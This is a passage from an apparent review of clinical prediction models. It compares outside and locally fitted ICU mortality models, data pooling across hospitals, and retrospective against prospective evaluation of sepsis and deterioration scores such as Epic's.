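Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, used data from 50,106 intensive care stays in 46 American hospitals. They fitted a logistic regression with 82 features to data from half of the hospitals and tested it on the other half. Its AUROC was 0.854 in cross-validation on the first half and ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 across individual hospitals in the second half.

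At the largest test hospital, the researchers set aside 500 patients for testing and used increasing numbers of the remaining patients for both the outside model and a local model. The outside model had an AUROC of 0.849 at every sample size. The local model's AUROC was 0.614 when fitted to 200 patients and 0.796 when fitted to 2,400. The pattern was similar at two other hospitals.

The number of deaths probably matters more than the number of patients. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024), which used the same database, reports a death rate of 1.9% at that hospital. If the rate was similar in the earlier cohort, 2,400 patients included about 46 deaths, which is very few for fitting 82 features. At a hospital with a higher death rate, or for a model with fewer features, local fitting might start to work better with far fewer patients.

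Hospitals can also combine their data with other hospitals' data, and Shen and colleagues tested when this helps. They took 1,500 training stays and 400 test stays from each of 12 hospitals and fitted logistic regression, gradient boosting and an LSTM. In the logistic regressions, adding patients from a second hospital raised the AUROC by 0.08 in one case and lowered it by 0.01 in another.

They suggest choosing partner hospitals by similarity, which they measure with a classifier much like the membership model of Debray and colleagues. For one hospital, local data alone gave an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar ones lowered it to 0.826.

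These differences are small for a test on 400 patients, which would include only 20 to 40 deaths at the 5% to 10% death rates usual in these hospitals. The correlation between the similarity measure and the change in AUROC was also weak across all pairs of hospitals, at −0.30. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for the selection rule is weak. There is stronger evidence that the three learners tended to improve or worsen with the same changes of training hospital. If two teams fit different learners to different mixes of hospitals, part of the gap between their scores will come from the difference in hospitals.

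A fair external comparison therefore leaves all the models unchanged, recalibrates all of them, or refits all of them on the same local patients. Each option tests something different, and the models may rank differently under each. In the Epic comparison, the second version had local training and the first did not. This reflects how hospitals use the two products, but it does not show how the second version performs without local training. Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge this, because all four health systems had adjusted their copies of it.

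### What prospective tests add

Most of these studies ran the models on old records. In a prospective test, the model scores patients as they arrive, using only what the record contains at that moment. This rules out leakage from diagnosis codes or results that staff entered later. It also reveals practical failures, such as the missing blood counts in the first hour at Michigan, and shows how much work alerts create. Wong and colleagues counted every alert from the second Epic version separately and found that staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

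Mixing prospective and retrospective scores can make a comparison unfair. Edelson and colleagues used the Epic and Rothman scores that the hospitals had produced in real time, but calculated eCART and the points systems afterwards from the records. They acknowledge that the calculated scores might differ in live use. Staff could also see the live scores and act on them, which might have changed the outcomes.

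Live alerts can also distort the outcome. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so be counted as a correct prediction. Only the second version sent alerts during the study, while the first ran silently, so any such effect would have favoured the second. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. Running both versions silently side by side would avoid this problem, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

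A model with a lower AUROC can still be useful if staff respond well to it. The Epic Deterioration Index came fifth of six in the Yale comparison, but Edelson and colleagues cite a small study at Stanford in which patients who crossed the index's alert threshold seemed less likely to need emergency escalation than those who did not, presumably because staff acted on the alert. To learn which of two models helps patients more, hospitals would have to use both with the same response to alerts and compare patient outcomes.
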